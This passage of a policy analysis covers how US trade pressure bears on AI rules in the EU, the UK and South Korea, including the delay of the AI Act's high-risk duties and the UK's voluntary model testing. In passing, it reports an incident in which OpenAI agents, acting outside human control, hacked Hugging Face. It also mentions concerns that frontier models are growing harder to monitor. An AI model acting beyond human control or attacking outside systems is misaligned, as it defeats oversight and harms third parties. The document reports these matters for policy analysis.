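The European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on the amendment on 7 May 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The table compares the original law with the Commission's proposal and the May agreement. Its description of the agreement comes from White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. The final law kept the agreement's high-risk dates and its new ban.

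| Rule | Original law | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Agreement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | From 2 August 2026 | Once standards were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts | From 2 August 2027 | Once standards were ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
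| Watermarks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | February 2027 for systems already on sale | From 2 December 2026 |
| Public registration of systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Removed | Required |
| AI that creates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned, with compliance by 2 December 2026 |
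| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No change | No change announced |

Legislators made the Commission's proposal stricter in several places. They replaced a flexible start date with a fixed one, so the high-risk duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. They kept the registration duty, which lets the public see when a company has decided that, for example, its hiring tool is not high-risk. They also added the ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026.

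Some of the other changes are permanent exemptions. Makers of machinery now have to follow only the safety rules for machinery, instead of having to meet the AI Act's rules as well. The agreement also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system that only assists a worker or improves a machine's performance will not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. A factory could therefore install software that helps an operator save energy on a dangerous machine without taking on the high-risk duties.

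The amendment does not appear to have weakened the duties on general-purpose and frontier models. The Commission's proposal did not change the articles containing those duties, and none of the changes that White & Case lists affects the duties. In September 2026, two months after the amendment took effect, critics were still complaining about the full set of duties, and the Commission has since used its powers over these models to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

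The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Both delays were in the law the EU adopted in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so neither can be a response to his tariffs.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

The Commission's own explanation was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and secure, among other things, but it does not specify how accurate a credit-scoring model must be or how to measure it. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into tests. A company that passes the tests can presume it complies with the law. Without the tests, it has to devise its own way to prove compliance and hope regulators accept it.

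The standards bodies were due to finish the standards by April 2025 but were far behind, and White & Case writes that many of the standards and other support tools were still late in May 2026. In June 2025, before the joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told national ministers that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the act if the standards were not ready.

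European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. By November the Commission had accepted a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

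On 18 November, the day before the Commission's proposal, France and Germany, the EU's two largest economies, also called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk duties. They did so at a Berlin summit on reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology, which makes it less likely that they meant the call as a concession to Washington. In September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, had asked for a pause.

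The amendment was also part of a larger simplification programme. According to White & Case, the same package proposed changes to the EU's laws on privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing. The Commission had started to cut back its sustainability rules in February 2025, before Trump announced his reciprocal tariffs. That month Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the Commission was reducing technology regulation to encourage investment, not because of pressure from the Trump administration. She had an obvious reason to say so even if it was untrue, but the order of events supports her.

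The case that American pressure changed the high-risk dates is weaker. The US government made a documented demand about the AI Act, but it concerned the code of practice for general-purpose models. The US had strong leverage in 2025, but EU legislators agreed on the delay in May 2026, after the Supreme Court had ended the emergency tariffs. The causes within the EU were enough to produce the delay on their own.

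The EU's choice of which rules to relax also suggests that it was not mainly trying to satisfy Washington. It eased the high-risk duties, where its own companies had the most to gain. Those duties affect American suppliers too, but they burden many European banks, hospitals and manufacturers. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models, which the American letter had attacked, although relaxing them would have been a natural concession because most of the leading developers are American.

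American pressure may still have made the delay easier to accept. Officials who were unsure about postponing the obligations for high-risk AI systems could have seen better relations with Washington as another reason to do so. The reported contacts before the proposal make this plausible, but neither side appears to have published a record of them. Without one, the most likely conclusion is that the EU would have postponed the obligations even without the tariff threats, perhaps on a slightly different timetable.

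### Demands about platforms, competition and supply chains

The US government has put much more effort into changing the EU's platform laws than into changing the AI Act. American officials object that the Digital Markets Act applies mainly to American companies and that the fines are excessive. In December 2025, USTR threatened European service companies over that act and the Digital Services Act. MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) lists the recent fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €120 million for the social network X. USTR added that it would take "a similar approach" to other countries that copied the EU's strategy.

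ITIF quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that his office was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". The Korea Times (2026) reports that he said at a congressional hearing that month that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, South Korea and Australia.

The EU carried out its side of the tariff deal despite the talks. In June the European Parliament approved the tariff cuts by 440 votes to 151 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). The vote left the future of the two platform laws unresolved. The EU gave its final approval later that month, with safeguards, according to Law360's *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*.

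The dispute escalated in July, when 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking him to act against the EU's technology rules, including by opening trade investigations, according to *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026). The letter concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has consistently denied that these laws single out American companies.

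Two days after the reports of the letter, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. According to USTR, Greer said a real dialogue could take place only "during a ceasefire" and calculated that the EU's fines on Google came to more than 2% of the EU's budget. Trump announced the Section 301 investigation the next day. He promised the fines would be "entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff "at the earliest possible moment" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

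USTR does not appear to have published a notice opening that investigation. The announcement may have been mainly a bargaining move, or the office may have been busy with its other Section 301 cases. Without a formal case, there is no list of the EU practices under investigation, so it is uncertain whether the AI Act would be included. ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement as a response to the Digital Markets Act and the fines. Trump also complained about fines, but the EU had not fined any American company under the AI Act.

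The American demand of August 2026 had even less to do with AI. On 14 August Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, wrote that it was "time for the EU to deliver" on the framework deal. CTV News reports that he attached a long list of American concerns about two laws on companies' environmental and human rights duties, including in their supply chains. The attached document warned that the United States would take "any actions necessary" if the EU did not resolve them.

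Puzder's demand also shows how an official can later restate a framework deal in stronger terms. In the text quoted by Business Recorder, he wrote that the EU had committed "to ensure" that the two laws met American concerns about trade. In the joint statement, the EU committed only to "undertake efforts to ensure" that they do not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. An American official could similarly present the promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" as a promise to change the AI Act.

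The Commission replied that its rules and regulatory autonomy were not "up for negotiation", according to S&P Global's *US seeks further changes to EU due diligence law* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with its record, since it had agreed in the joint statement to propose changes to one of the two laws and had been discussing the Digital Markets Act with Greer's office since the spring. The Commission could answer that discussing how a law works is different from negotiating its contents.

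The table sets the main American demands beside what the EU did.

| EU law | Main American demand | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Oppose the draft code of practice (April 2025) | Published the code; later delayed the high-risk duties |
| Digital Markets Act | Reverse the fines and change how the EU enforces the law | Held talks, then fined Google €890 million in July 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Stop treating American platforms unfairly | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 |
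| Supply-chain and sustainability laws | Limit their effect on American companies | Simplified them, though Washington wants more |

The EU changed its sustainability laws the most, and those are also the laws on which it made specific promises in the joint statement. Domestic companies had lobbied against them too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the promises caused the changes. It does suggest that American pressure works better when European governments and companies already want the same changes.

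### Whether the act burdens American firms most

In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for ITIF in September, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will pay a disproportionate share of the act's costs because they supply most of the AI that it regulates most strictly. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained such a model, seven are American and one is European.

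Nagrath makes a similar argument about high-risk systems. She points out that police forces in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands use software from the American company Palantir, and cites an industry report finding that 65% of the main companies in European healthcare AI are headquartered in the United States.

Her other main objection is the size of the fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Nagrath puts its annual AI revenue at $13 billion. A 7% fine would be about $19.7 billion, more than its AI revenue for a year. She worries that such penalties would leave American companies with less money to compete with Chinese developers, who have few European customers and so face no comparable burden.

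The figures support the claim that the act affects American companies most, but they don't show discrimination. American companies have the most duties because they have the most customers and the largest models. The same rules would apply to a Chinese developer that sold an equally powerful model in Europe. By Nagrath's count, five of the 12 developers above the computing threshold are not American, including a European company.

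The computing threshold is also a reasonable proxy for risk, because models trained with more computing tend to be more capable and can do more damage if misused. The measure is rough, since a smaller model can be dangerous too, but the act lets a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and lets the Commission designate a smaller model that does. American officials would have a better complaint if the Commission used this discretion to exempt a European developer while refusing similar requests from American ones.

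The argument about fines needs correcting because the 7% maximum applies to banned practices, such as social scoring, where people are treated unfairly because of how a system rated their behaviour. For developers of general-purpose models, the maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, 3% would be about $8.5 billion, which is still very large relative to its AI revenue. The EU's privacy and competition laws also base fines on total revenue, because a company with many other businesses could otherwise treat a fine as a minor expense. The rule applies equally to large European companies such as SAP and Siemens.

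The July amendment weakens part of Nagrath's case because it delays most of the costs for high-risk systems until December 2027. Palantir and the healthcare companies get the same extra time as their European competitors.

The Commission does not appear to have answered Nagrath directly. It has responded to similar complaints about the platform laws by saying that the EU does not target companies by nationality and will not bargain away its right to regulate. Neither reply addresses her point about competition with China. A European official could add that developers of powerful models need to test them for dangerous abilities anyway, so much of the cost would exist without the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code that requires such testing.

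### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has begun to use its powers over American AI developers, cautiously so far. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

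Uuk reports that Virkkunen illustrated the Commission's worries with a case in which OpenAI agents acting outside human control hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. She warned that such incidents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

Information requests are the mildest of the Commission's powers. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, which may include access to source code. It can then order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and it can impose fines. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the Commission to take all these steps if necessary. According to Uuk's summary, they also want the EU to build the capacity to check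 what developers report, because the strictest duties depend largely on companies' statements about their own models.

If the Commission fined OpenAI or withdrew one of its models, American officials might call the decision discriminatory, as they did with Google. The Commission would have a stronger defence than in the platform cases if it could point to a specific incident that harmed Europeans. Asking Mistral the same questions after a comparable incident would also help.

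The political risk of such a decision is hard to judge. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that Brussels and Washington have been moving closer on AI governance and other digital policies, but that mistrust prevents them from admitting it. He traces much of the mistrust to Trump's attempt in early 2026 to acquire Greenland, which made many European officials more determined to reduce their dependence on the United States. That may make the Commission less willing to give way. But Scott notes that Poland and other eastern EU states are reluctant to loosen their ties with Washington, often for national security reasons.

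After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI in the hope that Trump is now weaker, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI rules, though it would take time. The president still has his tariff powers, however, because Section 301 lets the administration impose tariffs without a new vote in Congress.

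USTR already has one tariff decision on the EU pending under that law. In its November findings on manufacturing, it proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The Commission may have to decide what to do about OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers while USTR is still deciding on that tariff.

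## The United Kingdom's delayed AI bill and its deals with Washington

The United Kingdom had left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it was free to write its own law for frontier models. The Labour Party promised one in 2024 but has not introduced it in government. British officials instead test new models by agreement with the developers, most of which are American. Washington can disrupt that arrangement without tariffs by asking the developers to stop cooperating, as the White House did in September 2026.

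### From a promise in 2024 to a refusal in 2026

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which set out the new government's planned laws, was vaguer and named no AI bill. In November, the week Trump won the US election, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said a bill would follow in 2025. It would turn the developers' voluntary promises on testing into legal duties and make the government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), more independent of ministers.

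According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the bill would have required companies to provide their models to the institute for testing. The government never published a draft, so it is unclear whether the institute could have delayed a model's release or what penalty a company would have faced for refusing.

By February 2025 the bill had been delayed until at least that summer. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. Kyle moved to the business department in September. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the technology department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the break-up led peers to question his plans for AI. Kanishka Narayan, a minister who attends Cabinet, took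 over AI policy.

The new government's statements on AI legislation have varied. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a spokesperson warned against assuming that existing rules would always be sufficient. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government was considering the "full range of potential interventions". Soon afterwards, at the Labour conference, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought this overstated the law. In any case, copyright law would not protect Britons from a model trained in California. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against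 growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds was more definite on 6 December, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it took a legal step to regulate frontier AI. He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Removing the risks, he said, was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). More than two years after the manifesto, Britain has no frontier AI bill.

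### What the two deals contain

Britain made two framework deals with the United States while the bill was delayed. The first, the Economic Prosperity Deal of 8 May 2025, cut the American tariff on up to 100,000 British cars a year from 27.5% to 10%. In return, Britain gave American beef and ethanol better access to its market. Reynolds helped negotiate this deal during an earlier spell as business secretary. Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the second, the Technology Prosperity Deal, that September.

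| | Economic Prosperity Deal, May 2025 | Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | No commitments on AI regulation | Joint research, exports of AI models and data centres, and closer alignment of AI policy |
| Digital rules | A promise to negotiate digital trade provisions | No commitment to change British tax or online safety law |
| Testing | Further talks on accepting each other's product tests | Cooperation between the two governments' AI testing bodies, and joint work on standards |
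| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding |
| What Washington also wanted | An end to Britain's digital services tax | Changes to the tax and to online safety and food rules |

Neither deal prevents Britain from passing an AI safety law. Britain has accepted source-code clauses in its agreements with the EU and India, but it has none with the United States. The digital provisions promised in May 2025 could add one. If it matched the clause in Malaysia's agreement, a British regulator might find it harder to demand an American model's weights.

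The technology deal is more relevant to the bill because in it the two governments agreed to pursue AI policies that favour innovation. American officials could say that compulsory testing goes against the spirit of that promise. British officials could answer that the deal also supports AISI's work with its American counterpart on measuring what advanced models can do.

American companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the technology deal (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). This gave ministers a reason to protect the deal. In December 2025, newspapers in both countries reported that Washington had suspended it out of frustration with slow progress in the wider trade talks. The reported grievances included the digital tax and food standards but not AI testing, and Britain had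 no AI bill at the time.

Kirkwood cites the Financial Times for the restart of talks on the technology deal in February 2026, but writes that the deal was still only partly revived in October. The British government continued to speak well of it. Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* that Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested in June that Britain and the EU explore a similar partnership.

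### Where Britain has not yielded

Britain kept its digital services tax in the May 2025 deal, which left in place a 2% charge on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump threatened in April 2026 to "impose a big tariff on the UK" over the tax, according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), an article for a campaign group that wants to keep it. His June threat of a 100% tariff over such taxes applied to Britain as well as the EU, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026).

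In August, after the administration said its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", the government indicated that it might reconsider the tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). But in late October Kirkwood still described efforts to reach an agreement on the tax as stalled, and the government does not appear to have repealed it.

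Canada gave up a similar tax within days of a threat. Britain had two advantages. It sends a much smaller share of its exports to the United States than Canada does, and by 2026 Trump could no longer use the emergency tariff law. The British government also hasn't conceded on the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. American officials have criticized the act as a threat to free speech.

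Both the tax and the act were already law when Trump returned to office. To give up either, ministers would have to defend the reversal in Parliament, and scrapping the tax would also reduce Treasury revenue. They could drop the AI bill by leaving it out of the legislative timetable. Britain's record on the tax is therefore a poor guide to how firmly it would defend a rule it had not yet passed.

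### Whether ministers delayed the bill for Trump

The claim that ministers postponed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration comes mainly from anonymous Labour sources who spoke to the Guardian in February 2025. Computing repeated their account, as did TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, so neither confirms it independently.

The sources also disagreed. A senior Labour figure said there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another source said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the first source was right, there was hardly a bill to delay. The second described a worry about investment, which ministers might have had under any American president.

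City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports that the government said on the record that it was refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked whether the bill's absence was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. Her question shows that the suspicion was widespread in Westminster, but she offered no new evidence for it.

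Other decisions from the same month fit the Guardian's account. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and it changed the testing institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". The government gave its own reasons for both, including that the declaration didn't adequately address national security. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials, days before Burnham took office, that he would not target American technology companies. This is good evidence that British officials worried about Washington's reaction to technology policy in general, but it doesn't establish that anyone discussed the AI bill.

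Domestic problems were also enough to slow a bill down. Starmer's government had made AI investment central to its growth policy in January 2025, and new duties on developers did not fit easily with that. In the spring, the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill over a dispute about copyright and AI training. Adding copyright to the AI bill then made it larger and more contentious. Kyle's departure, the change of prime minister and the end of the technology department each meant that new people had to decide whether they wanted the bill.

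American officials do not seem to have asked Britain to drop the bill in any published letter or statement, whereas the US Mission to the EU wrote to oppose the EU's code of practice. American pressure probably contributed to the delay in 2025, but domestic causes alone could have produced it.

The evidence is stronger for 2026, because Reynolds said publicly that the possible loss of American models was a reason not to legislate. This looks like regulatory chill, although the feared penalty is the loss of a product rather than a tariff. Reynolds did not specify who would withhold the models. A developer might decide that the British market was not worth complying for, or the US government might tell it not to share them. The events of September had given him reason to take the second possibility seriously.

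### How the institute tests models

The government set up AISI in 2023, and it now has more than 100 technical specialists. A developer that agrees to a test typically gives them access to a nearly finished model before release, often through an API. The specialists may ask the model to break into a simulated computer network or help with a dangerous biology experiment, and they try to get around its safeguards. They then tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides whether to change the model or delay its release.

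Such tests can produce important results even when no law requires them. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. Developers also benefit, since they get a skilled outside check at little cost and can tell customers that a government has examined their model.

But AISI is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Developers do not have to submit new models or report serious incidents. If the institute concluded that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the developer disagreed, neither the institute nor a minister would have a specific power to stop the release. The committee wants Parliament to provide such powers.

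Onwurah had raised a similar concern in a letter to Narayan on 4 September, after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its staff cannot easily join those calls because their work depends on the goodwill of the companies that a new law would regulate.

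### The White House's request in September 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September, it had not given AISI the model to test. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. By 25 September it had declined twice within a month to submit a model (Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

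Politico had reported a likely reason the day before. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access to partners abroad.

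The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has no role in trade policy. Nothing published suggests that it was a punishment for British regulation, and Britain had no frontier AI law. Even so, the episode shows how easily the arrangement could stop working. The developers had broken no contract or law, and the British government could only ask them and Washington to reconsider.

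It did so with some success. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. British diplomacy may have helped, but the administration's own policy was also changing. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

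Narayan confirmed that tests of the latest models were under way and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request involved only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement doesn't establish that those two companies had resumed sharing their models before release.

### Whether a law would hold up better

American trade officials have few grounds to object to voluntary testing, because a company that dislikes it can decline. A compulsory test could lead to a complaint that Britain was discriminating against American companies or obstructing their trade. Officials also fear that AISI would lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites.

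The September episode weakens that argument, since Britain lost access to at least one important model without having passed any law. A legal duty would at least have given Anthropic a reason to tell the White House that it could not exclude Britain, and given ministers something to enforce.

But a law could not have guaranteed early access either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It could, for example, ban the sale of an untested model to British hospitals, but it could not easily make a company show that model to British testers before releasing it in the United States. If Washington forbade the company to share it, the company would probably obey and postpone the British release. The ban would still protect the hospitals, but a criminal elsewhere could already be using the model to attack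 British computers.

The harm from such a ban would depend on how many developers stayed away. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation for the delays. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7%. The EU's higher figure suggests that stricter regulation may add to the delays, though apparently not by much.

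OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in the EU despite the AI Act's testing requirements. This is some evidence against Reynolds's fear of losing access, but it isn't conclusive, because the EU is a much larger market than the UK and a developer would give up far more by leaving it.

Some duties would put less at risk than compulsory testing. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents that affect Britain, which would not depend on seeing a model early. Ministers have taken a step in that direction with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly aims to protect essential services such as energy and health. On 19 October they tabled an amendment meant to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

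Smith, who is critical of the amendment, says it would go much further. If an energy company used an American model, the developer might count as a critical supplier, even if it had no office in Britain. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its model or require it to run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused. If Smith is right, the amendment would create some of the powers that the abandoned AI bill was meant to provide, though only for models that essential services rely on. The government plans to settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, so American developers will be able to argue for narrower powers before any model has to be tested.

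## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its trade deal with the United States

Britain held back its AI bill, but South Korea brought a general AI law into force while bargaining with Washington over tariffs. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) counts Korea as the second jurisdiction with such a law. Ten weeks before the law took effect, Korea had promised the United States that American companies would not face "unnecessary barriers" in Korean rules on digital services. American officials have since complained often about Korean digital policy, but hardly at all about this law.

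### What the law requires

The strictest everyday duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people in fields such as medicine, hiring and lending. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, a company that offers such a system must manage its risks, be able to explain the system's results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the company must also try to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product.

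It isn't always clear who has these duties. The law applies to companies that "provide" AI. At a seminar covered by 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own model to screen borrowers. The bank could say that it provides loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants that a model assessed them. Korean business groups, on the other hand, worry that the law covers too much. According to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the law in October and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers.

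Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report these steps to the science ministry. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The International Trade Administration also lists as criteria that the model uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. The law does not appear to require ministry approval or testing by an outside body before a model is released.

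South Korea's legal safety duties for frontier AI came after the EU's duties for the most powerful models, which began in August 2025. Officials nonetheless described South Korea's as the first anywhere, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

The ministry does not appear to have named any company above the threshold, and developers seldom publish how much computing they used. Probably fewer developers exceed it than the 12 that Nagrath counted above the EU's lower threshold. The most likely candidates are the largest American developers, such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, while Korean developers probably fall below it. American officials could call that discriminatory in effect, but the ministry said it had considered foreign practice when choosing the figure, including the 10²⁶ standard used in the United States.

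The labelling rules apply to many more companies. Anyone who provides generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot or game can do this with a logo or a pop-up. If users can download or share a realistic image, video or recording, the output itself needs a clearer label.

A foreign company with no office in Korea may also have to appoint a local representative. The duty applies if the company had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, earned at least 10 billion won from AI services, or averaged a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year. It can also apply after the ministry fines a company for ignoring a suspension or correction order. The requirement gives Korean officials someone to contact, but not access to source code or model weights.

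The Act's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about $20,000 (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Korean ministry has also postponed most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. American developers therefore risk much less in Korea than in Europe, which may be one reason Washington has left the law alone.

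### What Korea promised in November 2025

The two governments published their deal on 14 November 2025 as a fact sheet on a meeting between Trump and President Lee Jae Myung. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), both countries promise to ensure that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws and policies on digital services, including those on network usage fees and online platforms. They also promise to make it easier to transfer data abroad, including location data.

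The fact sheet refers to AI as a field for Korean investment and military cooperation, but it does not mention the AI Basic Act. American officials could still argue that the promise on digital services covers rules on chatbots, because a chatbot is a digital service. They could cite the words "unnecessary barriers", since a rule can treat every company alike and still be unnecessary. If Korea required all large developers to file a safety report, it could answer a complaint of discrimination by pointing to equal treatment, but it would still have to persuade Washington that the report was needed.

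No tribunal could decide that question, because the fact sheet is a political commitment. It has no articles on enforcement or entry into force, unlike the ten agreements on reciprocal trade. Lee called it "an explanatory document" when he announced it, according to Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means*. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on U.S.-Korea Joint Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as "laying the ground for terms" of a deal. The committee that oversees the two countries' free trade agreement was supposed to adopt a plan of action with the details by the end of 2025. The free trade agreement is binding and has been in force since 2012, but the fact sheet does not amend it.

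Korea still has strong reasons to keep its commitments. The United States agreed to reduce its tariff on Korean cars to 15%. That tariff rests on Section 232, a national-security law, so the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling did not affect it, and the president could raise the rate again without Congress. The United States also made promises to Korea about chip and medicine tariffs. Besides trade, the fact sheet covers American troops in Korea, nuclear deterrence and approval for Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines. Korean trade officials have to consider all of this before refusing an American request, much more than EU or Malaysian officials do.

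American officials reminded Korea of their leverage several times in 2026. On the day of the Supreme Court ruling, Greer raised the possibility of new investigations of individual countries, including over digital services taxes, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger*. On 9 March the Korean trade ministry said it was "untrue" that USTR would investigate Korea's digital practices under Section 301. Two days later USTR included Korea in its Section 301 investigation of excess manufacturing capacity. In April Greer called for results on digital policy and added, "We have tools at our disposal" (Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*).

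### What the Americans objected to

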